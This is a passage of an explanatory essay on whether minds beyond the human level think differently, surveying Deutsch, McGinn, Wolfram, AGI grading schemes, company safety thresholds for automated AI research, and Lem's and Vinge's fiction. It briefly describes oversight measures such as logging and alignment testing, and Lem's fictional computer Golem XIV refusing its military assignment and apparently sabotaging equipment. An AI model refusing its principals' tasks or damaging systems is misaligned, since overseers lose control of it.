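Vinge's thought experiment about the dog shows that running one kind of mind for longer may never produce the ideas of another kind. However, it concerns the gap between dogs and humans, and his argument depends on a similar gap above humans. Someone could accept everything he wrote about the dog and still think that the step from dogs to people was the last of its kind.

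### What computing power adds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones that grow with computing power. Most of these advantages fit one or two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, although the list isn't sorted that way.

| Advantage | What more computing power allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
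| Internal processing | More steps in the same time, or more lines of thought side by side | Speed; collective |
| Working memory | Far more material in use at once | Quality |
| Copying | New instances that start with the original's memories | Collective |
| Shared experience | Many copies learning from what each one has done | Collective; possibly quality |
| Moving between computers | Upgrades to faster or larger hardware | Speed; collective |

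More computing power clearly makes it possible to run minds faster and to run more of them. Its effect on their quality is less certain and comes mainly through larger working memory, which could let a mind see connections between things that a person can't consider together. Shared experience may also help, because what a million copies learn can improve the next version of each one. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom expected better architectures and learning algorithms to improve the quality of machine minds. He thought these advantages were harder to predict than processing power and memory, and possibly more important.

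A larger capacity could have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to summarise. A machine that can transmit everything may not need such ideas, so it may never form them or may form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

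### David Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that humans have already passed the only barrier that matters. He is responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply to Rees. Deutsch answered that if Rees meant human brains lack speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. If Rees meant that no amount of equipment would help, he was claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considered the same as appealing to the supernatural. In Deutsch's view, humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.

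Deutsch guesses that any true AI would be a universal explainer too, and therefore a person. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test proposed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Altman imagined a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. On his theory, though, the model would not be a higher kind of mind than the physicists it had outperformed.

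The part of the argument about equipment rests on work by the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine, with the right program, can carry out any computation that any other can. Ordinary computers come close to this ideal. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, Deutsch said that his own computer falls short only because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. A person following simple rules with a pencil can also carry out any of these computations, given enough paper.

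Deutsch gave a fuller version in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview. He argued that because brains are universal, their hardware limits only their speed and memory, and any technology that made another mind faster could make human minds faster too. He applied the same reasoning to specialised hardware. If an alien understood something we don't because of an extra brain region, that region would affect the rest of its brain by sending signals, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same for a human.

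### What universality proves

If a superintelligence's thinking is computation, Turing's result establishes that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of it, but in practice the time matters. If a machine performs $10^{15}$ operations in one second, a person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce them. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. Computers that can in principle run the same programs still differ enormously in speed and memory.

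A person can also carry out every step without understanding the result. One commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* mentions the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding, so he needs the separate claim that humans are universal explainers.

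Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone transferred the program by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the ape may already have good enough hardware, yet it can't learn quantum theory on its own. Humans might be in the same position with some other theory. To rule this out, Deutsch has to assume that the human program, unlike the ape's, can develop into any explanation. He thinks the abilities that make up a person arrived together in one jump to universality, but he calls this a tentative assumption.

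Patel objected that people differ too much for all of them to be universal explainers. In one literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't reliably do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, so it is hard to imagine them inventing quantum computing. Deutsch attributed such differences to culture, knowledge and interest, except in cases of brain damage. Patel then pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch thought the similarity might have some cause that nobody has measured, which is possible but gives little support to his theory.

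Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is weaker than his argument from computing. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but it isn't supernatural, and a theory that only a larger mind could understand might be just as natural. Deutsch has a better reply in the interview, where he asks anyone who calls something impossible to explain why. Mathematicians can prove that some questions are undecidable, but Rees offered no comparable reason for a limit on human understanding. The demand is fair, but a limit could exist without anyone having proved it.

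Universality also leaves open how hard it is to find an explanation. In Ashby's terms, each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Suppose the right explanation is one of $2^{100}$ possibilities. A blind search that checks a billion candidates per second could take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A mind a million times as fast would still need up to 40 million years. But a mind with enough judgement to ignore all but $2^{50}$ of the candidates would finish within two weeks at the original speed.

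Nobody searches for theories blindly, so these times are only illustrative, but they allow speed and judgement to be compared in bits. Thinking a million times as fast contributes about 20 bits to this search, while the better judgement contributes 50.

### Colin McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some truths are permanently beyond the human mind. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the type of mind, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey. Monkeys, in turn, can't grasp the concept of an electron.

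McGinn thought that humans can't form the concepts they would need to understand the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He took this property to be entirely natural, so Deutsch's complaint about the supernatural doesn't apply to him.

It is hard to tell when the definition applies, because a problem that people can never solve may look exactly like one they haven't solved yet. The comparison with animals is also imperfect, because monkeys have presumably never wondered about electrons, whereas people ask how brains produce experience. Perhaps a mind that can ask a question can always find its answer, but nobody has proved this, and McGinn would deny it.

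McGinn started from Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. One of his main arguments is that the mind consists of specialised modules, none of which suits these questions. The philosopher Diana Pérez finds that argument inconclusive, because even if each module has a limited job, people may be able to combine the modules' outputs or use tools to go further.

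Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn shows only that people would find the right answers psychologically hard to grasp. This doesn't mean people can't arrive at a true theory. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone can work out how many corners it has. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, so a four-dimensional cube has 16.

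The objection allows for a more modest kind of superiority. A mind that could picture the four-dimensional cube could hold the same theory as people do and still see at a glance what they have to calculate, and notice questions they would never think to ask.

### Stephen Wolfram's bigger brains

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram combines parts of both positions in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). Like Deutsch, he thinks that very simple systems can perform computations as sophisticated as any. But he expects bigger brains to do things that ours can't, because brains turn a great deal of information into a small number of decisions, rather than performing arbitrary computations.

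Wolfram argues that for many processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. But any such process also contains "pockets" of regularity where a shortcut exists. For example, a short formula predicts when a falling stone will land, even though the stone involves vast numbers of atoms. Wolfram describes science as the discovery of more of these pockets, and suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of them in mind.

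He puts a human brain at about 100 billion neurons and a cat's at about 100 million. Language that combines words into sentences becomes possible somewhere between the two, and he asks what might appear at 100 trillion. A human language has roughly 30,000 common words, and a bigger brain might handle millions. It could then express in one word what now takes a phrase, though its language would take longer to learn and might be worse at shades of meaning, as technical jargon often is.

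People can keep only five to seven items in working memory, and a larger store would allow more deeply nested sentences. Most people can follow "the mouse that the cat caught escaped" but struggle with "the mouse that the cat that the dog that the boy fed chased caught escaped", which uses the same grammar. Wolfram also expects a bigger brain to control more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

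Wolfram's evidence for new kinds of ability is mixed. Artificial neural networks have passed a series of thresholds as they grew, which suggests that size can produce abilities that smaller networks lack. But past thresholds don't guarantee more, and Wolfram concedes that cats may lack language partly because they have no suitable way to speak. He also finds that most higher abstractions use familiar patterns of reasoning once he understands them, which fits Deutsch's view better than Vinge's.

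Wolfram also suspects that some highly abstract constructions are beyond any brain-like system, whatever its size. He thinks a bigger brain could give people a rough version of its thoughts, but that they would miss much of the rest, just as a dog that recognises only "sit" and "fetch" can't follow a conversation about philosophy.

### When a difference of degree acts like a difference in kind

A gradual improvement can abruptly change what a system can do, often because a task has a deadline. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A perfect decision that took a full second would be useless. He adds that computers in the 1990s could plan routes, a task where a minute's delay was acceptable, but they could drive in natural environments only once they could make decisions within seconds.

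Limits on memory and lifespan can also put an explanation out of human reach. If an explanation takes 200 years of study and nobody can divide the work, no human will ever reach it unaided, while a mind like ours running at ten times the speed would need 20 years. Dividing the work often helps, but Wolfram points to analogies between distant fields, such as using an idea from relativity in evolutionary biology, that require someone to know both. As human knowledge grows, each person knows a smaller share of it, and a mind with room for all of it could find connections that no human specialist would notice.

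People can overcome a limit of this sort with more time or better tools. Most readers can use a pencil to work out the sentence about the mouse, for example. McGinn's kind of limit would remain however much paper, time or teaching people had, as the dog's apparently does. Fictional scales often place barriers of that kind between their levels. Every intellectual limit that people are known to have overcome was of the first kind, but this is weak evidence that there are no others, because people can't give an example of an idea they are unable to form.

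Even a limit on human understanding that could be overcome in principle may last for a long time. Deutsch's claim concerns what humans could understand with unlimited additions to their brains. One commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* accepts that a gradually augmented person might come to understand anything, but doubts that this person could explain it to the original, unaugmented person. A child in kindergarten could learn the rules for manipulating the symbols of logic without knowing what they were for. People might likewise be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, and even check it line by line, without knowing why it took those steps.

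## Which levels do researchers and companies assign to AI systems?

Most schemes for grading AI systems use measures such as test scores, the jobs a system can do, how much it speeds up research, or how quickly it improves itself. A system can rank at the top by one of these measures and near the bottom by another. Most schemes leave open whether a mind above the human level would think in a new way, which is harder to observe.

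### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, set out the best-known scheme in *Levels of AGI*. The scheme grades a system by how well it performs and how general it is. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills (definition reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024).

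| Level | Cut-off | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People hired online to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
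| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To count as an expert translator of Finnish, a system must do better than 90 per cent of the people who can translate Finnish. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a general system has to meet the cut-off on most tasks, but not necessarily all.

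Morris and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at Level 5, which means it outperforms 100 per cent of humans. The level can't be used to rank systems above that threshold. If the best person alive scores 160 on some test, systems that score 161 and 10,000 both outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues also suggested that a superintelligence might have abilities that people lack altogether, such as communicating with animals. Percentiles can't rank systems on those abilities either, because a system with even a slight ability of this kind would outperform every human.

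The grid classifies a system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it has nothing in between, and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The 2024 paper on specialized generalist AI instead adds a "broad" column between narrow and general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reported that systems of around 2024 still reached only "Emerging AGI" (Level 1), the level ChatGPT had been given the year before. Genewein and colleagues say that the models of 2026 fall short of AGI. Their bar for AGI is slightly lower than Level 2, so if they are right, these models would still be at Level 1. Oddly, the "most tasks" rule puts a system that beats every human at some things on the same level as one that is somewhat better than an unskilled person, so the label leaves out most of what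 a user would want to know.

### A profile of ten abilities

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposed grading ten abilities separately: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or speech), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Morris and Shane Legg, who both worked on the earlier grid, are co-authors.

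For each ability, an evaluator tests the AI on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to people, and then works out where the AI falls in the human distribution. The resulting profile could show that a system reasons better than 99 per cent of people but learns from experience worse than most.

This comparison uses a demographically representative sample of people, whereas the 2023 grid used skilled adults. This makes it easier for a system to rank highly on some tasks. Hardly anyone in a representative sample of British adults reads Finnish, so a program that could just about read a Finnish menu would rank near the top, but near the bottom among people who read Finnish. The change matters less for abilities that everybody uses, such as memory and attention.

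Many of the tests the framework needs didn't exist when it came out. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to build them, focused on five of the ten abilities. A profile based on the human distribution also has the same ceiling as the grid, since it can't show how far a system is above the best person in the sample.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) had already produced a profile of this kind and combined the results into one score. It took ten cognitive domains from a long-established theory of human intelligence and defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both were very weak at storing long-term memories. The percentages measure progress towards a human target and stop at 100, so the scheme has no superhuman levels.

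### OpenAI's five stages

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages of AI. The stages are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which act on a user's behalf; innovators, which help to invent things; and organisations, which do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's executives said the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

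The stages rank roles. A role can require several abilities, and a system can fill a later role without filling the earlier ones. For example, AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, so it isn't a chatbot, but on a strict reading it would be an innovator because it has contributed to invention by helping scientists look for new drugs.

The scale also has no stated test for moving up a stage. A system that does the work of a corner shop and one that does the work of a car manufacturer would both fit the description of the fifth stage, although these are very different achievements. That stage doesn't have to be superhuman either, because organisations of people already do such work. A system that replaced an average firm would reach the top of OpenAI's scale but fall far short of the 20,000 coordinated experts that Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat.

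### The milestones of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. It has four milestones, each with an estimate of how much faster algorithms would improve than if people did the research without AI. The estimates hold computing power fixed.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Research multiplier | Time for a year of human-only progress |
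|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, better and much faster than the best engineer | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the cognitive work in AI research, at the level of the best researcher or above | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 1.5 days |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |

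The first multiplier, a fivefold speedup in research, is small compared with the coding ability that is supposed to produce it. By the scenario's detailed definition, a company with a superhuman coder could run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. That is at least 900 times as much coding. Research speeds up much less because experiments still take time to run and someone still has to choose them.

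The multipliers are forecasts, not part of the definitions. A system that could do everything a superhuman coder does would qualify as one whether it sped up research by a factor of two or ten. This makes the scale easier to use than OpenAI's, because a company could check the coding claim first and measure the speed-up separately. However, the first three milestones concern only AI research, so a system could reach the third while being very bad at medicine or diplomacy.

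Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model in December 2025. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the earlier model's, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The group also defined superintelligence more exactly. In virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence must outperform the best humans by at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on a test and the best human scores 80, the gap is 30 points, so a superintelligence must score at least 140.

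That rule needs only an interval scale, and it asks much less of the machine than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

### A Kardashev-style scale for autonomy

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) complained that ladders with levels such as "reasoners" and "organizations" describe stages without measuring anything. His Autonomous AI (AAI) scale sets numerical requirements for every level. It borrows little from Kardashev except numbered types, and it does not measure energy.

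Chojecki's scale scores an agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and work done per dollar. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into one index, so a zero on any axis with nonzero weight makes the index zero. Chojecki also defines a self-improvement coefficient, the amount the index rises per unit of resources spent. If an agent spent $10,000 on improving itself and its index rose from 0.60 to 0.63, its coefficient would be 0.003 per thousand dollars.

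| Level | Name | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-0 | Fixed automation | Follows scripts, and fails when a screen layout changes slightly |
| AAI-1 | Agentic language model | Does some planning and uses at least three tools, but doesn't improve itself |
| AAI-2 | Self-improving AI | Improves in one domain for seven days, and keeps 80 per cent of its index through a week of software changes without human repairs |
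| AAI-3 | "Baby AGI" | Improves at a minimum rate in several domains, and finds and installs a new kind of tool |
| AAI-4 | Full AGI | Matches human professionals in every family of tasks, and keeps improving |
| AAI-5 | Superintelligence | Passes the six gates below |

The gates for AAI-5 are:

1. The agent beats groups of experts by a standardised margin in every family of tasks.
2. Its self-improvement is steady or accelerating in at least 80 per cent of the families, and slows only slightly in the rest.
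3. It scores at least 0.9 for coordination and for accuracy about the world, and for physical action if it has a body.
4. It scores at least 0.9 for work done per dollar, under the same price limits as its rivals.
5. It scores at least 0.8 for innovation, which depends on how often it adds useful tools and successfully revises itself.
6. Its index is two fixed steps above the AAI-4 level. With the step Chojecki uses as an illustration, each one divides the remaining distance to 1 by about 2.7, so an agent that had reached AAI-4 at 0.88 would need 0.98.

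The margin in the first gate is the agent's average lead divided by the uncertainty in that lead:

$$m = \frac{\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here the two $\bar{q}$ terms are the average scores of the agent and the experts, $s$ is the standard deviation of the agent's lead from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2. With invented scores for a family of five legal tasks, the calculation looks like this:

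| Task | Agent | Expert group | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a contract | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Find precedents | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Summarise a case | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Predict a ruling | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Advise a client | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The standard deviation of the leads is 0.032. Dividing it by the square root of 5 gives 0.014, so the margin is 0.02 divided by 0.014, or about 1.4, and the agent fails. If the family had twenty tasks with the same average lead and spread, the margin would be 2.8 and the agent would pass, although it would be no better at law. The margin measures how sure an examiner can be that the agent is ahead. With enough tasks, a lead of two points in a hundred, or even a fifth of a point, counts as superhuman. Nearly every definition of superintelligence requires a large lead, but this gate doesn't. The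 sixth gate partly makes up for this by requiring a high overall index.

The result of the gate for accelerating improvement can depend on which formula the examiner chooses. Gains in an index that can't exceed 1 must shrink as it approaches 1, so Chojecki offers two formulas that stretch the top of the scale before the examiner looks for acceleration. Suppose an agent's index goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, with the same spending on each step. One formula, $-\ln(1-C)$ for an index $C$, gives two equal gains of 0.69, which is steady improvement and passes. The other, $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$, gives gains of 1.10 and then 0.85, which is a slowdown. Chojecki requires the examiner to publish the choice of formula, which prevents cheating but doesn't settle which formula is right.

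The scale gives self-improvement so much weight that some of its rankings are strange. An AI that outdid every living scientist but never changed itself would rank no higher than AAI-1. An AI far above all humans could fall short of AAI-5 just because its progress had started to level off.

Chojecki also offers a theorem that an AAI-3 agent will reach AAI-5 in a finite time if certain conditions hold. One condition is that whenever an axis is below its threshold, it rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources. Another makes the same assumption about the margins over experts. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, because any gap that keeps shrinking by at least a fixed amount eventually closes. The conditions exclude the case that a sceptic about Good's loop has in mind, where each gain is half the size of the last.

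A further condition is that the self-improvement coefficient keeps rising for as long as the agent spends resources. Taken literally, this is impossible because the index has a maximum of 1. An index of 0.7 that rose steadily by 0.05 per unit of resources would reach that maximum after six units. The condition could hold for a while, perhaps long enough for the agent to reach AAI-5, but the theorem was supposed to establish whether it would.

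Nobody has yet applied the full procedure in Chojecki's paper, whose experiments are synthetic, to a real system. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), published a month later, replaced the single index with a separate score for each family of abilities, equal to the agent's worst result in that family. An agent with 0.9 on one memory test and 0.4 on another would score 0.4 for memory.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

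AI companies use their own levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Several of these levels concern a model's ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up this research could soon lead to models with other dangerous abilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

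Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, also has separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At each level, the framework calls for tighter security against theft and a review of the safety case before large-scale use, including use inside the company. In 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its High level, and Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own thresholds.

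Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities as a whole start to improve at twice the expected rate, and twice the fastest rate the company had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The second also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

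Anthropic explains what it means by twice the rate with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, the total effect is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of

$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress and computing power still grows threefold a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in one year, which would normally take three. *AI 2027* assigns a superhuman coder a fivefold multiplier, which would be more than enough. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, as Anthropic clarified in April 2026 when it rewrote an ambiguous sentence in the policy.

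Crossing the threshold used to have more drastic consequences. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically testing its models' alignment. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report about models over the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

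Anthropic says that it has not crossed the threshold, but it has become less comfortable saying so. In February 2026, under an older version of the rule, it ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but admitted that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September, it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

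The evaluator METR read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. At that rate, the ninefold gain in the example above would become 76-fold instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

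A line at exactly two would be hard to apply even if all the evidence were public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Crossing the line also changes little, since a company that improves its models 1.97 times as fast as before faces much the same dangers as one at 2.03.

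In November, Anthropic again declined to trigger the threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted its judgments on biological weapons and misalignment but objected to this one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to METR's estimate, published days before, and described such decisions in general as "a function of vibes". There is less dispute about the other way of crossing the threshold, which is to replace the researchers altogether. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

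## How does fiction rank minds above the human level?

Some novelists have ranked minds by how they think, with a barrier between one kind of thought and the next, whereas AI companies mostly rank systems by what they can do. A story can't be evidence that such barriers exist, but a writer who invents a scale of minds has to decide what separates the levels and how a mind gets from one to another. Most researchers' scales leave these questions open.

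### Golem XIV and the zones of silence

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem presented his ladder of minds as a lecture by Golem XIV, a fictional computer that the American military builds to plan wars. Golem refuses the job, turns to philosophy and lectures to human audiences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lecture XLIII, which describes the ladder, came out in Polish in 1981. Golem's claims are fiction, though Lem mixed real science into them.

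Golem's scale puts the human brain at zero and gives animals negative values. Golem asks its audience to imagine strengthening a human brain as if blowing up a balloon. The brain's IQ climbs to 200, 300 and 400, and then the brain enters a "zone of silence", like a balloon rising into cloud. If it comes out at the top, it is a stronger and very different mind. Above that zone lies another, and then another.

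A brain growing through a zone becomes paralysed, because it can no longer work in its old way and can't yet work in the new one. It is like a shop that has too many orders for the owner to remember but hasn't started writing them down. Natural evolution can't cross a zone, because animals have to survive in every generation and paralysed ones don't. According to Golem, the human brain stopped developing at the first zone because of the limits of protein as a building material.

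Golem crossed that zone by splitting itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. In natural evolution a paralysed animal would die, but the rebuilding part gave the paralysed part a helpful environment. Golem also prepared an emergency routine to revive itself if the crossing failed. It admits that it had "more luck than sense", and it later realised that the routine would have been useless, because the changes are partly irreversible and nothing can restore a mind that has begun to disintegrate.

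Every zone has more than one exit. The first has two, and Golem XIV happened to take the shorter and easier one. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, took the other, rose higher at first, and then got stuck and broke down. Its builders did not understand what was happening and called it a "schizophrenic defect". A third machine, Honest Annie, has crossed a further zone with at least three exits, and even Golem XIV learns little from talking to her.

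An exit from one zone can look like a success but leave the mind in a form that can never cross the next, so past crossings don't guarantee future ones. Golem compares such exits to the insects' external skeletons. There are more species of insects than of all other animals together, but in Golem's view none of them can ever outgrow that early design. Golem gives no odds for crossing a zone, but if each crossing had an even chance, a mind would get through ten in a row about once in a thousand tries.

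Differences between people hardly matter on this scale. Golem says it is better to be an ordinary man than a genius among chimpanzees. It argues that geniuses achieve far more than average people, though their brains are only slightly different. Chalmers put the whole range from the average person to the smartest between two of his thresholds, while Golem would put all of it close to zero. Speed doesn't decide a mind's rank either. According to Lem.pl, the writer's official website, Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a human, but it explains its superiority by saying that it belongs to another species.

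The ladder of minds may have a top. Golem says a brain in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one in the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava, so a growing mind eventually has to leave Earth. It guesses that the highest minds become collapsed stars that think at the edge of a black hole. In the preceding lecture, it says the known laws of physics set a limit, but wonders whether a mind could change those laws.

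### A trap or a tunnel

Golem claims that no mind can know whether a zone is a trap or a tunnel before entering it. It models this claim on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list the axioms, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from them. A richer set can prove those statements, but there are others it can't prove.

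Golem's argument about minds has a similar structure:

1. A mind can describe itself only as well as its level allows.
2. To be sure that a crossing will work, it would need to understand the mind that is supposed to come out on the other side.
3. That mind is richer than the one making the plan, so the planner can't understand it well enough.
4. A mind that has already crossed would understand, but it no longer needs the plan.
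5. At the next zone, the same problem returns.

Golem concludes that such tasks can be solved only "from the top down", and compares the higher minds to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate has on him.

The second step is the weakest, because a designer can have good reason to expect a design to work without fully understanding the result. People who write a chess program can't predict its moves, but they may correctly predict that it will beat them. Gödel's theorem concerns what a set of axioms can prove and doesn't imply that a builder must understand everything a machine will think. Logicians have also studied what a program can prove about its own successors, but Golem doesn't rely on any such result. Golem says it could demonstrate precisely why there can be no general theory of crossings, but it never does.

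Even without a general theory, a mind might learn enough about one particular crossing to make it fairly safe. Golem concedes that insoluble problems sometimes have approximate solutions, and it used one itself. Its argument also does not rule out help from a mind that has already crossed, but Golem thinks such help would give people the results of higher thought without the understanding, leaving them like children who never grow up.

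Observers below the zone also can't tell whether it traps a mind or lets it through. In the book's afterword, Golem and Honest Annie fall silent one night after a surge in power use that lasts nine minutes. Investigators find damage that most experts believe the machines caused deliberately. Years later, the narrator still doesn't know whether the two reached a higher level or met with disaster on the way.

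David Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. Golem agrees that people can go on learning without limit, but "only in a human way". It compares them to a traveller who can go round the Earth forever without finding an edge, although the surface is finite. Similarly, someone who counts 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on can continue forever without reaching an odd number. Science could therefore progress endlessly while some ideas remained permanently out of reach. This doesn't establish that any such ideas exist, and Golem only asserts that they do.

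It is unclear how much of this Lem believed. In a 1972 letter quoted on Lem.pl, he told his translator that he could say things through a computer that he wouldn't otherwise dare to say. In a later comment on the book, he wrote that Golem's views were generally his own, exaggerated, though he didn't share its opinion that human emotions are redundant. He discussed evolution and personality there but not the zones of silence.

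### Vernor Vinge's zones of thought

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the limit on a mind depends on where in the galaxy it is. The Unthinking Depths surround the galaxy's core, and even human intelligence is impossible there. The Slow Zone, which includes Earth, is the next region out. People can think there, but nobody can build a truly intelligent machine or a faster-than-light ship. Both become possible in the Beyond, where machines work better the further they are from the core. The outermost region is the Transcend, where superintelligent beings called Powers live.

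A machine in the novel can therefore change its abilities by moving. A ship that travels inwards from the upper Beyond loses its cleverest functions on the way, and a civilisation that wants to become a Power has to move outwards. The boundaries can also shift, so a mind may lose abilities without moving.

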